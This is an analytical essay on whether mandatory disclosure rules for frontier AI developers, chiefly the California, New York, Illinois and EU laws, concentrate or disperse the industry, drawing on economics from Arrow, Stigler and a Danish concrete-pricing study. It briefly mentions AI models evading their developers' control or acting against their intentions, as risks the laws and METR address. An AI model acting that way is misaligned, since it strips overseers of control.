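# Does mandatory disclosure of frontier AI research concentrate or disperse the industry?

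## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and what concentration means

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Until 2025, they decided for themselves what to disclose about those models. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August of that year, and in September California enacted SB 53, the first American state law on frontier AI safety. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Lawmakers wrote these rules chiefly for safety, but mandatory disclosure also affects competition. It could help entrants, the firms trying to get into the market, or protect incumbents, the firms already established there.

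A disclosure mandate could concentrate or disperse the industry because it gives entrants information they did not pay to produce (a knowledge spillover) but also makes them pay to comply (a compliance cost). California's legislators seem to have considered both effects. The findings at the head of the statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), include the claim that greater transparency can advance competition and the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what companies must disclose, and to whom.

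### What a rule can force into the open, and who sees it

Some disclosure rules require facts about a company, such as who owns it, where its offices are and whom officials should contact. Others require facts about the safety of its models, such as which dangers it tested for, what the tests found and what went wrong after release. A rule could also cover the research itself, meaning how the company built a model, what its experiments found and which expensive approaches failed.

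These disclosures differ greatly in how much they help a firm trying to build a competing model. An ownership register doesn't help at all. A published testing plan helps somewhat, since a newcomer can copy it instead of inventing one. Research helps the most, so disclosing it also does the most harm to the company that discloses it. Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for the harm a firm suffers because rivals learn from its disclosures.

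Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. Rivals can read a document that a company posts on its website, but not one it files with a regulator who must keep it confidential. The company pays to write the document either way, so moving an item from the public to the regulator keeps the compliance cost and removes the spillover to rivals. An outside auditor may see more than the public or the regulator, including unredacted originals, but must also keep what it sees confidential. An audit mandate, a legal duty to have an outside party check what the company discloses, is therefore a separate instrument from the duty to disclose. It makes the published information more trustworthy and raises the compliance cost, but adds little to what competitors can read.

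### The law in December 2026

The three American laws share their main definitions almost word for word, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes them as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". Each defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table is based on the SB 53 text in AGORA, the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

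| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who must comply | Frontier developers; most duties fall only on large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research exempt | Same as California | All providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
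| What the company publishes | Safety framework; report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form; summary and redacted copy of the audit report | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use | Same as New York | Technical documentation on request; serious incident reports; under the code, full framework and model reports |
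| What the company may redact | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Same | Under the code, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, yearly, for large developers | No audit of legal compliance; the code calls for outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

Commentary on these laws often describes outdated wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, compares the California law with a New York bill that covered developers spending over $100 million on computing and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and on 27 March 2026 signed an amendment that replaced it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.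 The final version uses the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same caps, while California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The switch from a computing test to a revenue test matters for entry. A new laboratory with rich investors and no customers could spend a great deal on training and still fall outside the "large" category, whereas the earlier New York test would have covered it. But the revenue test includes affiliates, so a young laboratory controlled by a technology giant does not benefit.

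Frontier developers below the $500 million exemption threshold have only light duties. When they release a model, they must publish seven basic facts: their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The enacted text requires only large developers to summarise their risk assessments, although the Future of Privacy Forum's account implies that every frontier developer must do so. In all three states, the penalty clauses for these disclosure duties also name only large developers.

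Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers only about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no existing model meets the law's computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that count, so the figure is best taken as a rough estimate.

Those few companies must each publish a framework describing how the company approaches ten topics. The topics include the thresholds at which it would consider a model capable of contributing to catastrophe, the protections it applies above them, its security for model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risks of using its own models internally. "Catastrophe" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping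 with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The statutes set the topics, but each company decides how to address them, and no state prescribes a threshold or a test. New York's wording is slightly stricter, requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A company that breaks its published framework can be fined, so the framework is in effect a binding promise on terms the company chose.

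Developers must publish a transparency report for each new model. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include all this in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish when they release a model.

Much of the rest never reaches the public. Large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they choose another schedule. Both these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from public-records requests. The public will get annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

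New York and Illinois require a filing that California does not. Before a large developer may build, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, it must submit a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of running the law. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. New York's new office can also add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so the RAISE Act is the state law most likely to expand without another legislative vote.

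Illinois went furthest in checking compliance, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, although the company may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these safety audits of frontier models, but the law requires less. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law's disclosure section, including the company's own framework, and need not judge whether any model is safe. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, annual audits were also in SB 1047, the broader California bill that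 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, along with a shutdown capability and duties that began before training.

The EU's rules come closest to requiring disclosure of research. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it trained on, including its main data sources. It must also keep technical documentation covering the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the computing used and the evaluation results. This documentation would be valuable to rivals, but it goes to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must protect trade secrets in it. Companies that build products on the model receive a less detailed version. Only the training-data summary becomes public, and it describes the data sources without giving their proportions or the training method.

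Enacted laws require companies to publish safety information but very little research. None of the three states requires a company to explain how it trained a model, what its experiments showed about making models more capable, or which approaches failed. If a safety document includes such details, the company may redact them as trade secrets, provided it describes the nature of the redaction, gives a reason and keeps the original for five years.

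### Proposals that go further

Supporters of the present laws often treat them as a first stage. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three states, John Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. In their account, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government gains the means to check them. The enacted text develops the companies' role much more fully than the government's means of checking.

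One proposal would require companies to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators must persuade a regulator that a plant is safe before they run it. A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that releasing a certain model to the public will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. The company then splits that claim into smaller ones that together would establish it, such as that the model lacks certain knowledge, that the filters catch dangerous requests, and that the company would notice if either stopped being true. Each smaller claim rests on evidence such as test results or records of experts trying to defeat the filters. Readers can challenge any part of the argument, for instance by arguing that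 there were too few testers or that the smaller claims do not establish the main one.

Current law requires less than this. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing its general approach and a summary of results, without showing that the results justify the release. A published safety case would have to show that, and it might have to explain how the safeguards work to be convincing. It would therefore give both competitors and bad actors more to learn from.

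In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models. The state laws cover this subject only through the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. How far a developer has automated its own research is closer to a trade secret, because it bears on how the company works and how fast it may improve. If such a rule sent the information only to officials, it would inform policy without helping rivals.

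California may act sooner. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations, released on 18 November, include baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency shutdown powers and a cap on the use of AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*). The recommendations are not law, and they would add standards and inspection, which is different from requiring companies to publish more of their research.

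Other states with bills resembling SB 53 include Michigan and Massachusetts, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Bills in Congress include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), but Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Some state laws already provide for federal rules. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting, and Illinois can do so for its whole act if the federal rule also requires audits.

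### Three ways to measure concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or do most of its research. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight, so a firm with 40% of sales adds 1,600 points while a firm with 2% adds 4.

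A second approach is to count the firms that enter over a period and subtract those that leave. A third is to measure each firm's share of the research, using research spending, the computing used for experiments, or important results.

Counting firms can suggest that a disclosure rule opened the market even when the concentration index suggests the opposite. In an invented market, four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sales, so the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. After a disclosure rule, four newcomers enter and win 2% each, while the leader grows to 50%, the runner-up stays at 30%, and the other two shrink to 8% and 4%. The number of firms has doubled, yet the index has risen to 2,500 + 900 + 64 + 16 + 16 = 3,496.

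Research and sales can be concentrated to different degrees. Once a drug's patent expires, many manufacturers may sell it, though they did not discover it. Something similar could happen in AI if disclosure helped many small firms sell products built on other companies' models while a handful of laboratories still did nearly all the frontier research. Alternatively, good ideas could come from dozens of start-ups and universities while two companies with enough computing power and customers collected most of the revenue. Economists call such resources complementary assets, meaning what a firm needs besides an idea in order to profit from it.

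Concentration also depends on how the market is defined. A firm that adapts someone else's model for hospitals enters the market for AI products but not the market for frontier models. A claim that disclosure "concentrates the industry" therefore means little without a specified market and measure. How concentrated the industry is today is a separate question that can't be answered from the laws themselves.

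### How a study could isolate the effect

Much of the evidence from other fields comes from difference-in-differences studies, which compare a group that a rule covers with a similar group that it does not. Suppose country A makes private companies publish their accounts and country B does not. Before the rule, A gains 50 new firms a year for every 1,000 existing ones; afterwards it gains 58. Over the same years B's rate rises from 40 to 45 without the rule, so something the two countries share, perhaps a recovering economy, probably explains 5 of A's extra 8. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two changes, (58 − 50) − (45 − 40) = 3. This estimate assumes that A and B would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier years, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that they would have continued to. The estimate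 is wrong if A adopted the rule because its economy was already changing, or if firms moved across the border to avoid it. With disclosure rules, firms in B can also read what firms in A publish. If they learn from it, the comparison group has received part of the treatment, and the study will understate the spillover it was designed to measure.

This method is poorly suited to frontier AI. The laws apply to a handful of companies that sell in every state and post their documents online, so there is no unaffected group of similar firms to compare them with. Two of the four regimes have not yet taken effect. No one has yet measured how AI disclosure rules affect concentration, and the closest evidence comes from older mandates that covered some firms but not others.

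## The case that disclosure spreads the industry out

People who expect disclosure to disperse the industry start from a fact about knowledge, which is that using it does not use it up. They then argue from costs:

1. Any number of firms can use the same piece of knowledge at once, and passing it on costs far less than producing it.
2. A company keeps secret whatever would help its rivals.
3. Each newcomer therefore has to repeat work that somebody else has already done, including the experiments that failed.
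4. Publication spares newcomers that work, and it lowers the cost of entry by more than it lowers the leader's reward for doing research.

They also argue from reputation:

5. Investors and customers cannot easily judge a firm they have never heard of, so they favour famous ones.
6. When firms publish comparable information, an unknown firm can show how good it is, and a famous name counts for less.

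If the premises hold, more firms enter, and the leaders' share of sales and research falls.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

The cost argument goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treated invention as the production of information. Arrow thought a competitive market would not handle it well. If sending information to one more user costs nothing, everyone who could use it should have it free, because any price shuts out people who could have used it at no cost to anyone. Shell (1966) extended the point to the theory of economic growth, where the standard proof that competition gives the best outcome no longer applies because many firms can use the same technical knowledge without changing it.

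A company could sell its knowledge to newcomers instead of hiding it, but Arrow saw two obstacles. Any buyer can copy the information at almost no cost and resell it. A buyer also cannot tell what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. A frontier developer licensing a training method to a start-up would face both problems. So the owner usually keeps the knowledge in-house, which Arrow considered wasteful for society and sometimes bad for the owner too, since another firm might make better use of it.

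The case for disclosure as a public benefit is that most of the gain from publishing goes to people who pay the publisher nothing. A company that weighs only its own interests will therefore publish too little, and a government can require more.

Arrow, however, noted that free distribution "provides no incentive for investment in research", and he wanted government or another body not run for profit to finance it. A disclosure mandate secures free distribution but leaves private firms to pay for the research.

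### Paying again for other people's failures

Secrecy also makes research less efficient. Early in a field, nobody knows which line of work is best, so Arrow thought it important to try many approaches and drop the weak ones as results come in. Each decision should draw on everything learned so far, which is impossible if every project hides its results from the others.

Suppose that ten training methods look equally promising, only one works, and testing each costs $20 million. A laboratory that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, or $110 million. A newcomer that knows which method worked can reproduce it for $20 million. Five newcomers would spend an average total of $550 million without the published result and $100 million with it. Publishing a list of the nine failures would save them just as much, since it leaves one candidate.

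This arithmetic supports the claim about duplication, but it is not enough to show that entry costs fall by more than the leader's reward. The leader also paid for its experiments and now faces five competitors with the same method. If it had expected that, it might not have run the experiments, and there would be nothing to publish.

Arrow's paper contains a partial answer. He showed that a monopolist protected from new competitors gains less from an invention than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units of a product at a price of *p* dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from $60 to $50. The monopolist's best price earns it $400 before the invention and $625 after, so it gains $225. In a competitive industry the product sells for $60, and the inventor can collect a $10 royalty on each of the 40 units sold, for a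 total of $400. The monopolist gains less because the new profit partly replaces profit it already had. A dispersed industry could therefore have more reason to do research than a concentrated one.

This helps the case for disclosure less than it first seems to. Arrow assumed that the inventor could collect a royalty, but compulsory free publication takes that royalty away unless a patent or a head start preserves some of it. He also considered a firm closer to competition than to monopoly if its lead came from a past invention and others could still overtake it. The leading AI companies compete hard with one another, so they look more like that firm than like his monopolist, which is protected from competition.

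### Disclosure as a shared language

Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, and the economist Ilan Strauss make the best-known version of the reputation argument in AI. In 2023 O'Reilly called for an AI counterpart to accounting standards, with an independent body to write them, regulators to enforce them and auditors to check the results. The next year he and Strauss founded a research programme, the AI Disclosures Project. The project's *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets* describes the aim as doing for AI what accounting did for business, by giving outsiders a common language for comparing systems on fairness and safety as well as capability.

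Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, applied this to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic, both privately held at the time, disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies do, and the two writers argued that nobody could properly evaluate where capital was going as a result. They wanted companies that raise large sums from hundreds of shareholders to meet public reporting standards, and the American securities regulator to define which AI incidents a company must report. (Anthropic has since filed the registration statement that precedes a stock-market listing.)

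Comparable figures help an unknown firm only if it publishes them too. The American state laws require almost nothing of developers with revenue below $500 million, so they make the famous companies easier to judge but leave newcomers obscure unless they voluntarily adopt the same format.

O'Reilly and Strauss have since moved towards disclosure through protocols, the rules that computer systems follow to exchange information. When a browser requests a web page, for example, it also identifies itself, and the site can adapt its reply. O'Reilly (2026), in *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, calls such signals "functional" disclosures because another system acts on them, whereas a report to a regulator may only be filed. He now thinks functional disclosures matter most. He compares access to AI through a few companies' paid services to a railway, whose owner decides who may run trains.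 Models connected by open standards would be more like a road, where anyone can drive.

The main example is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic developed and lets anyone use free. It gives AI applications a standard way to connect to outside services such as the code-hosting site GitHub. Connecting ten applications to twenty services would otherwise take 200 connectors, but with a shared protocol it takes 30, one for each application and service. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argues that this lets small firms rent tools they would otherwise have to build, and makes it easier for customers to switch between models. OpenAI and Google announced that they would support the protocol.

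The protocol can carry only the data each service chooses to expose, and several platforms have restricted outside access. Moure and her colleagues therefore suggest rules to keep the largest platforms open to developers a user has authorised, modelled on the European law that made banks share account data with licensed rivals. They also want users to be able to move the "memory" an AI assistant builds up about them to a competing product.

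O'Reilly's *Protocols and Power*, a shorter version of the argument, acknowledges that open standards have a mixed record. The open protocols behind the web and email let anyone enter, yet Google still came to dominate browsers and email through better products and links between them. The argument also concerns the market for AI applications, and it calls for opening user data and technical interfaces. Because it holds that models are becoming interchangeable, it has little need to ask for the research behind them. It supports the claim that shared standards make it cheaper to enter the market for AI products, but offers little evidence on whether publishing frontier research would bring in new frontier developers.

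### Publishing research to spread power

Writers who want frontier research published worry mostly about power. They fear that a company that automates its own research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They care about market share because of what a dominant company might do with it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has gone furthest in calling for disclosure. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to think openness would be harmful because it would intensify the race between companies. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he wrote that he now expected rivals to race about as hard as they could anyway, and that secrecy would leave a few dozen people in charge of the most powerful systems, able to abuse them with nobody watching. He proposed that companies report publicly on what their internal models could do, publish their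 safety cases, and give access to at least ten thousand outside researchers.

By 2026 the group wanted much more disclosure. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends "total research transparency" as part of an agreement between the United States and China. Companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, while keeping model weights and some data secure. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models. The group argues mainly that governments and companies would make better decisions if outsiders could check the evidence, and secondarily that transparency would make power harder to abuse. It expects other companies to catch up, both because they could read the leaders' algorithms and because openness would make it easier for countries to agree to slow down.

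Unlike the cost argument, the plan does not depend on the leader keeping enough reward to go on doing research. The AI Futures Project expects the reward for inventing better algorithms to vanish once everyone can see them, and welcomes this because it wants companies to stop racing. The industry would disperse partly because the leaders had less reason to push ahead, which readers who want faster progress may not consider a success.

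The group's rough guess is also that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak with total transparency, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure perimeter and released redacted reports, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate. Researchers who come and go carry ideas with them, as Arrow noted of staff who change employers. On these guesses, nearly half of algorithmic progress would leak even under secrecy that lets people go home, so full publication would spread less additional progress than a comparison with perfect secrecy suggests.

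Drawing on her experience at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra (2026) argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* for full openness, which she says would let outsiders find risks they had not known to ask about. She concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and expects a more limited system of outside audits.

Some proposals would have companies share models instead of methods. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests requiring laboratories that use a new model internally to offer it to researchers at rival laboratories. This would prevent a company with the best coding model from using it to pull ahead in every other field. The proposal's admitted drawbacks include faster overall progress in the short term, and companies could evade the duty by charging absurd prices or serving a weakened version. It would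 also help only the laboratories on its list, so it might preserve competition among the leaders without helping new companies join them. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would reach more people by requiring large laboratories to release small "analog" models for anyone to study, trained similarly to their biggest models and distilled from them.

Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, shares the worry about power but proposes a remedy closer to Arrow's. He argues that scientists increasingly need permission from a few private companies to work at the frontier. He wants public and philanthropic money to fund a research commons with its own large-scale computing, and he rejects "openness at all costs". By his account, training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, so a university could not take part just by reading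 about the methods.

### Why companies do not publish enough on their own

If disclosure were profitable, companies might disclose without a law, and economists have a good argument that they often would. Suppose five firms sell products worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and only the firms know which is which. Buyers assume that a silent firm's product is worth the average, 60, so the two best firms reveal their quality. Buyers now know that the silent firms average 40, so the firm worth 60 reveals its quality too, and then the firm worth 40. Only the worst firm stays silent, and buyers can infer that its product is the worst.

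The argument breaks down when rivals can read what a firm publishes. Suppose publishing costs a firm 25 because competitors learn from it. The firm worth 100 still publishes, since it gets 75 instead of 60. The firm worth 80 then gets 55 by publishing, more than the 50 that buyers now assume. But the firm worth 60 would get 35, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent, so disclosure stops there. If the cost is 45, nobody publishes at all. The problem is probably worse for real research, because the discoveries that would most impress investors are often the ones competitors most want.

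The leading companies' conduct fits this case, since they seem to share technology that enlarges their own market and withhold information that would improve a competitor's product. METR published a report on AI risk in May 2026 with the cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Cotra recounts that every question had to bear obviously on the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, so METR could not ask for a detailed description of training. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies redacted what they liked. By contrast, Anthropic gave away its connection protocol, which makes its models more useful to customers.

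A mandate that binds every laboratory can also remove the risk of publishing first, which no company can do alone. Several laboratories might each gain from reading the others' failed experiments, but none would publish first, because the others could read its results without publishing their own.

Rivalry is not the only reason companies withhold information, though. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the industry as "not at the Pareto frontier", meaning that companies could reveal more without giving up security or trade secrets. A mandate could obtain that information with little harm to the companies, but information that the leader can reveal without losing anything is unlikely to help a competitor much.

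### Which premises evidence can test

Many firms can use the same knowledge at once almost by definition, although an entrant may lack the computing power, data and customers to act on it. The other premises can be tested. If companies hide what helps rivals, a mandate should bring out information they had withheld, and they should most strongly oppose disclosing the items competitors most want. If secrecy causes duplication, firms should abandon dead ends sooner once somebody publishes a failure. If publication lowers the cost of entry by more than it lowers the leader's reward, entry should rise after a mandate without an offsetting fall in the leaders' research. And if famous firms benefit from the ignorance of investors and customers, lesser-known firms should find it easier to raise money and win customers once comparable figures appear.

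## The case that disclosure protects the leading companies

Critics who expect disclosure mandates to protect incumbents make four arguments. Compliance may cost a small firm far more than a large one, relative to its size. Disclosure may reveal the one thing a small firm does better than anyone else. Incumbents may shape the rule to suit themselves. And firms that can see what their rivals are doing may find it easier to stop competing hard.

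These arguments are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others. For example, exempting small firms answers the complaint about cost, but it does not stop large firms from using published information to coordinate. Exposure and coordination would occur even if compliance were free, because both happen when rivals read the information.

### The same bill on a smaller income

Many of the costs of complying with disclosure rules are about the same for firms of any size. Suppose writing a safety framework, paying lawyers to check it and filing reports costs $2 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend 20%. The smaller company must then charge more, do less research or raise more money, and the expected cost may deter some founders from starting a company.

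The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) often makes this argument on behalf of "Little Tech", its name for start-ups. In *AI Model Facts*, its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, adds that penalties for inaccurate disclosures raise costs because firms must pay people to check for mistakes. Large platforms have lawyers and policy staff, whereas a start-up may not even have a general counsel. He expects a more concentrated market in the long run. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, the investor Guido Appenzeller describes companies of about seven people, most with computer science doctorates and none with legal training, for whom one impact report would be a major interruption. Neither Perault nor Appenzeller estimates the cost.

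The economist George Stigler may have found the same effect in an older disclosure law. Since the 1930s, American companies selling new securities to the public have generally had to register them and disclose their finances, under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared shares issued in 1923–28 with shares issued in 1949–55. After one year, the average new share had fallen about 18% behind the market in both periods, and he concluded that registration had done nothing important for the quality of new issues. But companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 issues in 1923–27 (72%) and only 6 of 26 in 1949–54 (23%). Stigler suggested that a major effect of the SEC had been to exclude new companies, and that registration might cost as much as 5% of an issue's value.

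The securities law scholar Joel Seligman rejects the conclusion about investors. Stigler's tables contained errors, and when Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them, the later shares did better in each of the five years after issue, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Friend and Herman also explained the missing companies differently, arguing that better information showed investors how risky some new issues were, so they declined to buy.

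Stigler's comparison cannot show which explanation is right. A depression and a war separated his two samples, and the minimum issue size rose from $2.5 million in the first to $5 million in the second, which would by itself exclude some young firms. Friend and Herman's explanation reflects better on the SEC, since disclosure is partly meant to warn investors about bad companies. But it weakens the claim that disclosure helps unknown firms raise money, because in this case better information may have made investors warier of them.

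Lawmakers usually respond to the complaint about cost by exempting companies below a threshold. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argued for basing it on revenue instead of computing or training costs, and California adopted a revenue threshold four months later. a16z then objected that the $500 million threshold could still cover a young company, citing one that had reached that annual run rate in about 15 months with a small staff. The law counts revenue from the previous calendar year, whereas a run rate projects a year's revenue from a shorter period, so such a company would have some time to prepare.

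In April, Axios (2025) reported that the firm's alternative was a short fact sheet with details such as a model's release date, supported languages and scores on standard tests. California's publication duties for smaller frontier developers are similar. The cost argument is therefore strongest against rules without a revenue exemption, and for firms that have only just crossed the threshold.

### What a small firm loses when rivals can look

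Suppose that compliance is free and every firm must publish how its products work. A start-up earns $30 million a year from a method that helps models read engineering drawings. A leading company reads the method, reproduces it for $5 million, adds it to a product that customers already use and takes two-thirds of the start-up's sales, or $20 million a year. The start-up can read the leader's methods too, but it gains nothing if using them takes $1 billion of computing power. Even if it won $20 million of sales from the leader, a leader with revenue of $20 billion would lose only 0.1% of it.

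The rule treats both firms equally, but only one of them has the complementary assets to use what the other publishes.

Exposure may also discourage research. The accounting researcher Matthias Breuer, writing in ProMarket about European financial reporting rules, suggests that firms may look less hard for valuable information if they know they will have to share the profits. He also found that fuller reporting increased entry and reduced concentration, so exposure did not protect incumbents overall, although small innovators could have lost out without this showing in an industry average.

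Current AI laws expose small developers very little, since those developers publish neither safety frameworks nor research. The argument is stronger against proposals to make developers publish nearly all their algorithms and experiments, especially if those proposals covered small laboratories.

### Who writes the rule

Seven years after his paper on the SEC, Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought firms would try to use the government's power to coerce for their own advantage. They could ask for cash, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a limit on entry does not. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters might reject such arrangements if asked directly,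 but they cannot vote on every question, so they leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion.

Stigler tested the theory on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. If organised interests shaped the limits, states should have allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear. Good roads should also have led to higher limits. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks, and together the factors accounted for about half the variation between states. The fit was weaker for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for those serving only one.

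This is good evidence that interest groups shape rules, but the winners included farmers and railways, while the regulated industry was trucking. Stigler's general claim is also stronger than his cases can support, as critics have said. According to the *Conversable Economist* blog (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has a milder version, which accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms, as when the cost of proving a drug safe and effective weighs more heavily on small innovators.

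People now call Stigler's idea "regulatory capture", meaning the shaping of a rule or regulator to suit the firms it governs. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the 1971 article never uses the phrase. In AI, an incumbent could capture regulation by openly supporting a law that requires what it already does, such as publishing a safety framework, while newcomers would have to build the same processes from scratch.

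Stigler also noticed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market, which works against this. When the government rationed oil imports, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest. The revenue exemption for smaller AI developers looks more like that quota than like the airline board's refusal to admit newcomers. The theory alone cannot show whether the leading AI companies shaped other parts of the laws. That would take evidence about their lobbying.

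### When rivals can see each other's prices

A Danish policy in the 1990s meant to help buyers of ready-mixed concrete seems to have helped the sellers. Producers posted list prices but gave customers confidential discounts that averaged more than a quarter. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to collect the prices customers actually paid at 18 plants and publish them firm by firm, hoping that buyers would shop around and push prices down.

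*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that prices of the two published grades of concrete instead rose by an average of 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. The Council released its first figures on 8 April, and between April and July prices rose by 20–25% around Aarhus, where the firms studied had nearly the whole market. Prices there had varied by up to 30% around the average, but by the end they varied by only about 2–4%.

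Secret discounts help keep firms competing. Suppose two suppliers of building materials each sell ten loads a month at $100, and each load costs $80 to make, so each supplier earns $200. If one quietly offers $95 and wins five of the other's loads, it earns 15 × $15 = $225. The other may not know why it lost them, since building work is irregular. But if the lower price becomes public, the other supplier matches it, and each then earns only 10 × $15 = $150. A public discount therefore brings one good month followed by worse ones, so neither supplier offers one, even if they have never spoken to each other.

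Albaek and his colleagues considered other causes of the jump. Construction was recovering, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The Council had some earlier prices but would not share them, and the researchers had no figures from regions where it published nothing. The evidence rests on the size and timing of the jump, which are hard to explain otherwise. The Council officially ended publication in December 1996.

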